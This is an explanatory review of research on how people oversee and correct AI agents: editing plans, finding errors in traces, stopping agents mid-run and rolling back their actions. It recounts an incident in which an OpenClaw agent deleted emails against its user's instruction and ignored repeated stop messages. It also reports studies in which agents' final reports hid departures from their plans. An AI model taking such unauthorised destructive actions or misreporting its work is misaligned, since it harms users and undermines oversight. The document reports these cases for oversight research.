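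| Tasks with a correct result | Neither | Checked actions | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Neither kind of involvement significantly changed the overall success rate, but their effects varied by task. In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, even though the plan was sound. People who checked the agent's actions could replace the itinerary, but there was nothing to fix in the plan. In the alarm task, the plan was also correct, and letting people edit it made the results worse. Some participants may have felt they should change something because the study gave them the tools to do so.

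Involvement also had costs. It increased people's mental workload, and they became less confident in whichever stage they had worked on.

The currency task shows how a wrong plan can survive review. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it missed a transaction. The task failed every time in the groups that could not edit the plan. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but at most 13% of people who could edit the plan got the correct result.

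He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Between 80% and 89% of those who could not edit the currency plan trusted it. Being able to edit the plan did not significantly improve participants' judgement of it.

The natural way to review a plan is to compare it with the request, and the currency plan would have passed because it covered everything the user had asked for. The problem was in how the software would turn the plan into actions, which was hard to see from the text. Language models also write tidy, logical plans whether or not the plans will work. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

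Approving a plan may even make later mistakes harder to notice, because an action that follows the plan looks correct. In the itinerary example, a plan might include the step "Check Monday for conflicts". The user would reasonably assume that the agent would schedule around her school run, but the agent treats tentative entries as free time. To catch this, she would have to see the result of the check, not just the step in the plan.

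The study's overall trust scores probably understate how well people judged which plans to trust, because He and colleagues counted trust in any imperfect plan as a misjudgement. The plan for paying a credit card bill was flawed, but it led to the correct result 78% of the time without the user's help, so trusting it was reasonable. Trust in the currency plan is better evidence of misjudgement because that plan could not succeed without editing.

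Editing a plan therefore seems to work better for expressing preferences than for finding errors, which fits how people used Magentic-UI. For example, a user knows whether she wants an early flight but may not be able to predict how the agent will interpret "check for conflicts".

### When neither side can do the task alone

A phone company's support agent can change a customer's account, but only the customer can change her phone's settings. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for this kind of shared control. In its predecessor, τ-bench, a language model played a customer who could only talk to the agent. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, such as one that turns airplane mode on or off.

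Barres and colleagues model the situation as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, each action moves the world to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means the players cannot see the whole state, and "decentralised" means each player chooses actions based on what it has seen.

In the telecom tasks, the state *S* consists of the company's records, the condition of the customer's phone and the conversation history. At each turn, one player uses a tool or sends a message. The transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* × *O* takes the current state and the players' actions *A*, and gives the new state and the players' observations *O*. A reward between 0 and 1 depends on the resulting state, such as whether the phone has a working connection. The agent cannot see or change the phone directly,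 so it has to rely on the customer.

Suppose a customer is travelling and has no mobile data. Data is switched off on her phone, and roaming is disabled on her account. The agent and customer could solve the problem like this:

1. The customer says that she cannot use mobile data.
2. The agent looks up her account and asks her to check her phone's status bar.
3. She checks it and reports that data is off.
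4. The agent asks her to switch data on. She does, but she still has no connection.
5. The agent enables roaming on her account, which allows the phone to connect.
6. The benchmark's software checks the phone's state to confirm that the problem is solved.

Neither the agent nor the customer could have fixed the connection alone. The agent also had to realise that the customer's fix was necessary even though it did not restore the connection.

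Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks in a solo version, with the agent holding all the tools. Sharing control with the customer lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points from the solo version, to 34%, and o4-mini's by 25 points, to 42%. Having to guide the customer explains only part of this drop. In the solo version, the agent received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it, whereas in the shared version it had to find out what was wrong. In three of 50 conversations that people checked, the simulated customer also made mistakes that prevented success.

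These scores are from June 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. The scores show that guiding a user was a separate source of difficulty for those models, but not how much difficulty it causes current agents.

A newer test suggests that the best models can now guide someone through phone settings fairly reliably. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), models watched a simulated user work and gave advice but could not act themselves. GPT-6 Astra helped the user complete 90% of phone-settings tasks within the time limit, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped complete 89%. The best results were much lower for cooking (61%) and household chores (16%). The phone tasks were probably easier than those in τ²-bench, because the models could see the screen and did not have to investigate a customer account.

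In the cooking and household tasks, the models' advice initially arrived after a short fixed delay. When Zheng and colleagues used the models' actual response times instead, Gemini 4 Argon's success rate in cooking fell from 61% to 33%. Even when a model detected a coming mistake, its warning could arrive after the user had made the mistake.

In this experiment the assistant corrects the user, so it does not show how well people correct agents, but they could face the same problem with timing. A CowPilot user has at most five seconds to read a proposed click, recognise that it is wrong and stop it, so someone who needs ten seconds to find the error would be too late.

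### Working without taking turns

In τ²-bench, only one side can act at a time. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel et al., 2024) removes this restriction. A user and an agent share a workspace, and either can edit it or send a message at any time. The system notifies both when the workspace changes. If the user dragged the Berlin meeting to Monday, the agent would learn of it without waiting for her next message.

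Shao and colleagues tested three tasks: planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing the part of a research paper that discusses earlier work. They first used a language model as the simulated user and gave it preferences and knowledge that the agent lacked. Collaborating often improved the quality of finished work, but it also made agents less likely to finish within 30 steps. This matters because the quality scores covered only finished work. The last column below counts unfinished travel plans as zero:

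| Travel planning | Finished | Average score if finished | Average score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 99.0% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simulated user | 94.1% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o alone | 87.3% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o with simulated user | 73.5% | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The collaborative agents in this table first decided whether to act, send a message or wait. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collaboration still helped after accounting for unfinished plans. With GPT-4o, the unfinished plans cancelled out the improvement in quality. A collaborative version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without that first decision finished only 68% of its plans.

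In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent and made sure that every task was finished. They preferred the joint result to one the agent had produced alone in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for the research-paper task.

These results are strong partly because the collaborating agent could learn the user's preferences along the way, while the agent working alone saw only the initial request. The people who judged the outputs had also helped produce one of them, and may have favoured it for that reason. The experiment did not include people working alone, so it does not show whether they needed the agent.

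Communication failed at some point in 65% of the sessions with real users. For example, agents worked without telling the user what they were doing, did not say they had finished, or summarized their actions poorly. In 40% of sessions, agents lost track of the situation, such as by ignoring earlier feedback and asking the same question again. People still usually preferred the joint result, so many of these failures must have been recoverable. But users had to do some of the recovery work, which a score for the final result does not measure.

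Between 21% and 32% of people's actions were also edits or other direct changes to the workspace. The share was highest in the research-paper task, where people had strong views about how to organise the material. In a smaller comparison, professional travel planners and data analysts preferred the open version to one with enforced turns 70% of the time. Some found the open version more efficient because the agent could keep working while they stepped in to guide it.

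### What simulated users can show about people

Several of these results depend on language models that play the user. Simulated users are cheap and do not get tired, and a researcher can give hundreds of agents the same customer with the same problem. They are therefore useful for comparing agents or isolating one cause of failure, as τ²-bench did by moving tools from the agent to the customer. They can also reveal what agents do wrong. In Collaborative Gym, most of the error types that were common with simulated users were also common with real users.

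Simulated users don't always behave as people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and varied less in their behaviour. They gave more information at the start, pushed back less often when something went wrong, and tended to rate the agent more favourably. A test with simulated users could therefore miss situations in which a person would want to take control.

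The choice of simulated user can also change an agent's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Compared with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

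Some simulated users do not follow their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether they leak information, invent facts or stop early. If a simulated customer volunteers a detail that the agent was supposed to ask for, the agent may pass without showing that it knows when to ask. Correcting these errors would make the test fairer, but a simulated user that follows every instruction can still behave unlike a person.

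Zheng and colleagues compared their simulated users with 45 people in the cooking task. The simulated users disagreed with advice about as often as people did and responded similarly to interruptions, but they talked to the assistant much more. An assistant that depends on users to say what they are doing could therefore do well in simulation but poorly in a real kitchen.

Magentic-UI's main evidence that working with a user improves performance comes from tests with a simulated user. On 162 questions that required web searches, files or calculations, the agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. It answered 51.9% correctly with the simulated user, which had a human-written plan for solving each question. The agent asked for help on only 10% of questions, but the simulated user also commented on its plans. On 18% of questions, the agent relied on the simulated user for the final answer, so part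 of the improvement may have come from those answers rather than from working together.

Mozannar and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time. But a real person can also approve a plan that will fail or spoil one that would have worked, as people did in the experiment by He and colleagues. Someone who already had a correct plan to compare with the agent's would be much less likely to make either mistake.

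## Can people find the errors in what an agent has done?

To correct an agent, a user first has to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is. If an agent buys museum tickets for the wrong day, the user has to notice the date and remember which day she wanted before she can tell the agent what to change.

The user's main source of information is the trace, which may contain the agent's plan, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, links to sources, and screenshots. Software automatically records some of this, such as the screenshots. The agent's model writes the rest, which can therefore be wrong in the same ways as the work it describes.

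In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people use traces from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype that lets users edit plans and take over the browser, to find errors. They ran three studies with 12 participants each. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

### Errors in everyday tasks

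In the first study, people used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. Mozannar and colleagues' paper on the prototype describes sessions with the same tasks and the same number of people, so the two papers probably draw on the same data.

| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 9 | 1 |
| Save all of a website's tuna appetisers to a file | 10 | 5 |
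| Compare annual aquarium passes with day tickets for a family | 12 | 10 |

The one wrong pizza order came from a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant needed to compare the log with the cart, because reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error.

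In the aquarium task, the agent often failed to find the youth ticket price and estimated it. This happened in six attempts, and only three of the people noticed. An error of $5 in the five-year-old's ticket would change the total by $20 over four visits, but the total would look just as precise. The three who noticed still did not get the right answer, so the number of wrong results overstates how many errors people missed.

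Nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace was too long, repetitive or hard to interpret. Some also had doubts they did not pursue. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

### Flowchart, citations or checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, with links to screenshots.
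- A citation display gave the answer and a short justification, with phrases that linked to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. For a museum membership, one assumption was that the family would not bring guests.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these displays to judge the results of finished runs. They could also open the full trace.

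| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but its lead over the flowchart on wrong answers was only about six judgements out of 23. Each display had its own set of tasks, so the specification's may have been easier. People also spent about a third longer with the specification and opened the full trace more often, which could explain some of its success.

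On average, participants ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last for overall preference. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, the full trace came first. They seem to have valued its detail but not enjoyed reading it.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

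Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For two separate sets of results, the formula is approximately:

*g* = (1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9)) × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

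*N* is the total number of results, and the first factor corrects for small samples. For example, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67. Correcting for the sample of 26 such judgements gives −0.65, a medium-sized reduction in time.

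| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new interface raised the number of correct judgements only from 35 to 37 out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the two extra correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting right answers.

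People who missed an error were much more confident with the new interface. Their average rose from between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident to nearly "quite confident" on the study's scale. The green ticks may have contributed, because the interface showed one whenever the agent claimed to have met a requirement, even if the claim was wrong.

Twelve people are too few to establish much about effects of this size. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate decline and a large improvement. A study would need about 240 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each person's scores with the two interfaces.

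The results for time and confidence are also weaker than the table may suggest. They compare only the cases in which people caught or missed an error, so the two averages may come from different people and tasks. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. The study therefore gives reason to suspect that a better display can create false confidence, but this needs support from other research.

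### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the comparison of displays, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that a summary of the process hides mistakes the agent made in carrying out each step, while a full trace includes so much detail that people overlook those mistakes.

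Suppose a flowchart for the Berlin trip reads "search fares, compare prices, choose the cheapest". This is a sensible procedure, but the flowchart would look the same whether the agent had compared two fares or fifty. If it had compared only two, the full trace would show this, but the user would have to find it among all the pages and clicks. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 records of agents using websites. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but only about three contained evidence needed to check the answer.

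The explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on participants' stated reasons for their judgements. Participants also used the process to find real errors. One realised that an agent looking for hikes recommended by parents had never checked whether the reviewers had children.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people a model's solutions to short problems in six formats, with errors planted in some of the solutions. The most popular format stated a plan and then carried it out. People located the planted error 57% of the time with this format and 95.5% with plain step-by-step reasoning. They also mistakenly saw errors in correct solutions more often with the plan format (19% compared with 8%).

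But another structured format, which split each problem into smaller questions, reached 90.5%, so structure does not always make errors harder to find. The plain list of steps may also have worked well because the solutions averaged only about four steps, whereas an agent's trace can be far longer.

Many users read only the agent's closing report, which can make departures from the plan harder to notice. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the final report mentioned about one action in eleven. Most omissions are reasonable, since few users want a list of every file the agent opened. However, the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. A user who checks the report against the plan she approved may therefore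 miss even large departures.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not determine how often the reports were false. They had a language model check the agents' claims, but it accepted many that a person reading the same log rejected.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that professional developers take shortcuts too. Experienced developers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, according to the review *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

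One possible remedy is to give people reasons to doubt a result. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had 125 people judge a model's answers to difficult exam questions, half of which it had answered wrongly. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation, including these:

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
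|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues favour giving arguments on both sides, the only one of these explanations that led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. But people accepted wrong answers just seven percentage points less often, and with only about 100 such judgements per group, that difference could be due to chance. Showing people the model's reasoning led to the same overall accuracy. Participants also couldn't check the answers themselves, whereas an agent's user can often open the website it used. For the Berlin trip, she would know what to check from even the brief warning "I compared only two fares".

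### When the correct answer changes

These experiments mostly treat an answer as right or wrong, but the people using Magentic-UI often had their own standards, which could change as they worked. Three people noticed that aquarium ticket prices varied by day. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. One of the three also noticed that they had received only five of the six tuna recipes, and decided that five were enough.

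Other users changed the task after seeing what the agent had found, so a result could match the original request but no longer be what they wanted. They added dishes after seeing a menu, or asked for a different format. One asked for a table comparing several restaurants when the original restaurant's website caused problems.

The agent also made choices that nobody had specified. It assumed that the family lived in Washington State when it compared prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, but that they lived elsewhere when it compared prices for the Seattle Aquarium. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium required residents to tick a box, so the agent seems to have done whatever was easiest on each site.

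A list of assumptions lets the user compare the agent's choices with what she wants now. If the report on the Berlin trip had included "I treated the school run as movable", she could have objected even though she had never mentioned the school run. This only works if the list includes the relevant assumption, and some participants worried that a short list meant the agent had left something out.

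### Newer evidence on finding errors

Zhang and colleagues found a pattern similar to that in the third Magentic-UI study when they tested HANSEL, which picks out the web pages an agent relied on and shows them as working pages with the agent's searches and filters still in place. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and submitted a corrected answer if they found a mistake.

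People gave the right answer 82% of the time with HANSEL and 75% of the time with an ordinary display of the answer, source links and steps, but the difference was not statistically significant. On tasks they got right, they took 130 seconds with HANSEL instead of 168. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7, although some had checked only that the agent took the expected actions, not that those actions were correct. Accuracy was also slightly higher in the Magentic-UI study, so a larger experiment might find a small real benefit.

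Other studies found more benefit from better displays. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested VibeTrace, which presents a coding agent's work as a diagram. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. With VibeTrace, they got 95% right, compared with 76% using the ordinary text log, and took less than half as long. In Hossain and colleagues' study of approval prompts, fuller information also helped people refuse harmful requests.

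VibeTrace's result may be consistent with the others. VibeTrace marks failed actions in red, which works when a command returns an error, but a guessed ticket price produces no error message to mark. The study's questions also told people what to look for, whereas someone checking an agent's answer may not know whether there is an error.

Two smaller systems improved users' understanding, but neither was shown to help users catch more errors. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people found information in traces 38% faster with the new system than with an existing tool. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, which shows changes to a spreadsheet one step at a time. Participants understood the agent's changes better, and some said it was easier to notice when an action was not what they expected. They also trusted PISTA more, which is an advantage only if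 the agent is reliable.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on why people miss errors. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions. They corrected 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

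In one task, the agent had to write code to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. But given a £20 charge and a £20 refund, the code would return £20 instead of zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 cases:

| What people did | Cases |
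|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

People corrected two more defects in other ways. They most often missed a defect early on, when they made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code (23 cases). They had evidence of the defect but failed to recognise it in only five cases. A clearer display could help with those five, but most people who missed a defect first needed to think of a test that the code might fail.

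Experience seemed to help, although the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers corrected 57% of the defects, and the six beginners corrected 17%. After participants saw their results from the first half of the study, their success rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second half. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Practice or differences between tasks may explain some of this improvement.

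Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one successful task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

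## Can a user redirect an agent midway or undo what it did?

A user who notices a mistake while an agent is working can stop the agent, correct its instructions or try to undo what it has done. How well these work depends on what the agent is doing at that moment. If the model is still choosing its next action, the harness can block it. Stopping the agent won't recall an email that has reached a colleague's inbox or a booking request that has gone to an airline, and the user may not know whether the booking went through.

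### What happens to a message sent mid-run

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. According to *Steering queue* in OpenClaw's current documentation, a message that arrives while the agent is working normally joins the current run but does not interrupt a tool call in progress. If the model has requested several calls to run one after another, OpenClaw finishes the current one, skips the rest and passes the message to the model. If the calls run in parallel, OpenClaw finishes them all before passing on the message. Even a message that arrives before any of the requested calls has started may not prevent the first one.

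OpenClaw's web interface has a "Send now" link that can interrupt some running tools. But if the tool is only checking on a background command, the link stops the check and the command keeps running.

This works for a correction such as "make it Tuesday", but not for an emergency. To end a run, the user needs a command such as "/stop", which OpenClaw handles separately and reports the outcome of. An ordinary message asking the agent to stop may only join the queue, so the user can't assume that sending it has stopped anything. Other products also queue some messages. According to Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*, a message to its coding agent either joins the current turn or waits for the next one, depending on the user's settings.

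### An agent that went on deleting emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails.

In a screenshot described by Willison (2026), Yue told the agent "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on its list to keep. By Yue's account, which Willison reproduced, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She stopped the agent there by killing its processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

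Accounts differ on how much she lost. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The agent probably didn't delete everything, because the command in the screenshot excluded recent emails and those on the list.

Yue had tried the same arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox, where it worked. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compact (shorten) the conversation, which removed her instruction, as can also happen in Claude Code. The small inbox never triggered compaction, so the test could not have revealed this problem.

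Nothing outside the conversation required Yue's agent to get approval before deleting an email. A standing rule or a mail connection with no permission to delete would have survived compaction, but Yue had neither. Yan cites the case as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

She also had no obvious way to stop the agent from her phone. According to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), written that January, messages sent during a run waited by default until the run ended. OpenClaw recognised some stop commands, but the earlier test in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* covers only single words, such as "stop", "abort" and "wait". None of Yue's messages was just one of these words. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that also recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". If Yue was using the default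 settings, "stop" alone might have worked where "STOP OPENCLAW" did not. With a stop button, she would not have had to guess the right words.

### A run as a stream of events

Stopping an agent doesn't undo its earlier actions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to decide which of those actions to undo when the user changes a request. It treats a run as a stream of four kinds of events: the agent's actions, the agent's thoughts, observations from the environment, and revisions from the user. The first three come from the execution loop, but a revision can arrive at any time.

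They also separate what the agent knows from the state of the world. Software can always remove recent material from the agent's conversation, but it cannot always reverse the agent's effects on the world. Zhai and colleagues therefore put actions into four classes:

| Class | What can happen afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing needs undoing, because the action changed nothing | Reading a file; fetching a web page |
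| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | No exact undo exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction; booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Settling a payment; deleting the only copy of some data |

Earliest-Conflict Rollback is a rule for handling a user's revision after the agent has started acting. The agent checks its compensable and irreversible actions in order and finds the first that conflicts with the revised request. It returns to the point just before that action, reverses or compensates for that action and everything after it where it can, and makes a new plan.

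The argument for this rule is short. If the agent returns to the point after action *k*, the cost is

cost(*k*) = compensation for actions *k* + 1 to *n* + work discarded from those actions

The agent cannot choose a *k* of *i* or more, because that would keep the conflicting action. It undoes and discards more as *k* gets smaller, so the best choice is *k* = *i* − 1. If the conflicting action is irreversible, such as sending an email, no choice of *k* can fully satisfy the revised request, even with a better model.

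### Changing the date after the booking

Suppose the agent in the itinerary example has taken five actions when the user writes, "Sorry, I meant Tuesday, not Monday":

1. It read her calendar (idempotent).
2. It searched for fares (idempotent).
3. It moved her flight to Monday (compensable).
4. It changed the itinerary (reversible).
5. It emailed Tomasz (compensable).

Action 3 is the first conflict, so the agent keeps the results of the first two actions, cancels the Monday flight, restores the itinerary and tells Tomasz that Monday is off. It then plans again, books a Tuesday flight, updates the itinerary and writes to Tomasz with the new day. The user pays whatever the airline charges, and Tomasz has received an email with the wrong day. She would have avoided both problems if she had written before action 3, which is a good reason for agents to leave bookings and messages until last.

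Following the rule literally may not give the best result. The airline might charge less to move her flight from Monday to Tuesday than to cancel it and sell her another, and Tomasz would rather get one more email than two. The agent also keeps its fare search results, which are of little use if they cover only Monday.

The agent can also miss a conflict under this rule, because it checks only compensable and irreversible actions. If the user had only moved the meeting from 14:00 to 15:00, the first conflict the agent found would be the email, and the itinerary would still show 14:00. The agent would have to notice the old time when it made its new plan.

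### How well the rule worked

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent plans an event, arranges travel or publishes a report. Each revision contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. A language model then scored the outcome from 1 to 5 against the revised request. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, the averages over 144 runs per method were:

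| How the agent handled the revision | Quality | Actions discarded | Text processed (thousands of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77 |
| Went back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117 |
| Read it and continued without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137 |
| Ignored it | 1.99 | 0 | 110 |

Going back to the earliest conflict produced results of nearly the same quality as starting again and discarded far fewer actions. But the agent processed more text, so this didn't save computing.

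The rule's benefit over telling the agent about the change is less certain, at 0.29 points overall. Zhai and colleagues also split the results by each task's reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. The rule was ahead by 0.28 points at one of the four ratios and tied or behind at the other three. Those figures cannot average to 0.29, so at least one of the published comparisons must be misleading.

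With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, the rule scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the revision (2.08), while starting again scored 2.48. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a model that can plan well after a rollback. Current models may do better than these two. However, StreamBench used simulated tools, and a real airline might refuse the cancellation.

### Restoring a saved state

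An agent can more easily undo its work if software saved the earlier state. Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, saves versions of the agent's environment, called statepoints. Each statepoint contains the files and running programs in the agent's sandbox and marks a position in the log of requests to outside services. It also includes a description of the state, and Planarian adds to this description what happened when the agent continued from there.

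To make a statepoint, Planarian waits for any tool calls in progress to finish, holds back new ones and briefly freezes the sandbox. Otherwise the saved files might come from before a database update and the log position from after it. To roll back, Planarian reverses the logged changes at outside services, starting with the latest, and restores the files and programs. It also has to wait for running calls to finish before it rolls back, so a rollback can't serve as an emergency stop.

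Planarian leaves the agent's conversation intact and adds a note about the restored state, so the agent still has a record of what failed. Zhai and colleagues' method instead cuts the conversation back to the chosen point. This removes plans that no longer apply, but it could also remove useful information the agent found later.

Planarian cannot save a copy of an outside service, so it records how to reverse each change. Before the agent alters rows in a database, for example, Planarian stores their old values. If it cannot make a request to a supported service reversible, it rejects the request. The only outside services the prototype supports are databases, so it could restore an itinerary file in the sandbox, but it could not restore the flight or undo Tomasz learning about the meeting. A version that supported email would have to reject every request to send a message, unless its developer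 counted sending a correction as undoing the original.

Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else is changing the same data. If someone else edited a database row after the agent did, restoring the old values could erase that person's edit.

Planarian slowed the agent only slightly, adding 1% to completion time on nine system-administration tasks, less than 3% on 16 software-configuration tasks and 3% on 50 database tasks. Saving a full copy each time added 20% and 59% on the first two sets. Planarian is faster because it saves only what has changed, and it can usually do so while the agent is waiting for the model. These tests replayed recorded runs, so they did not measure whether users would notice an error in time or choose the right statepoint.

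### Reversible actions for the agent, irreversible ones for the user

These systems suggest that an agent should be free to take any action it can undo, while the user decides about the rest. This rule follows from the earlier calculation of when to ask, because a mistake does less harm if it can be undone. Under this rule, the agent in the itinerary example could edit the document freely but would have to ask before booking. An agent could also have sorted Yue's emails into groups, but it would have needed her approval before permanently deleting any.

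Requiring approval for every irreversible action would interrupt users for many that hardly matter. Nobody can unsend a one-line "thanks", but a user who has to approve every such email will have less attention left for a prompt about a payment. Whether the agent asks for approval should therefore also depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

Letting the user decide whether an action goes ahead also protects her only if she refuses when she should. Yan's participants approved 45 of 107 prompts (42%) to permanently delete an old work timesheet, although their task did not require the deletion. Some may have thought the file was useless, and they had nothing to lose in a simulation.

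Someone also has to decide which class an action belongs to. An email is compensable only if a correction would be good enough, and that depends on what the email contained and who read it. StreamBench assigns each tool a fixed class, so a message about lunch and one containing someone's salary would fall in the same class.

The simple rule works less well for private data. Reading changes nothing, so it would be idempotent under Zhai and colleagues' classification, and the agent could read the user's bank transactions without asking. The transactions would then be in the agent's conversation, and possibly on the model provider's servers, and the agent could later include them in an email. Even fetching a web page can disclose private data, because the agent may include it in the address it requests. A rollback can delete the agent's notes, but it can't undo a disclosure to someone who has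 already seen the data.

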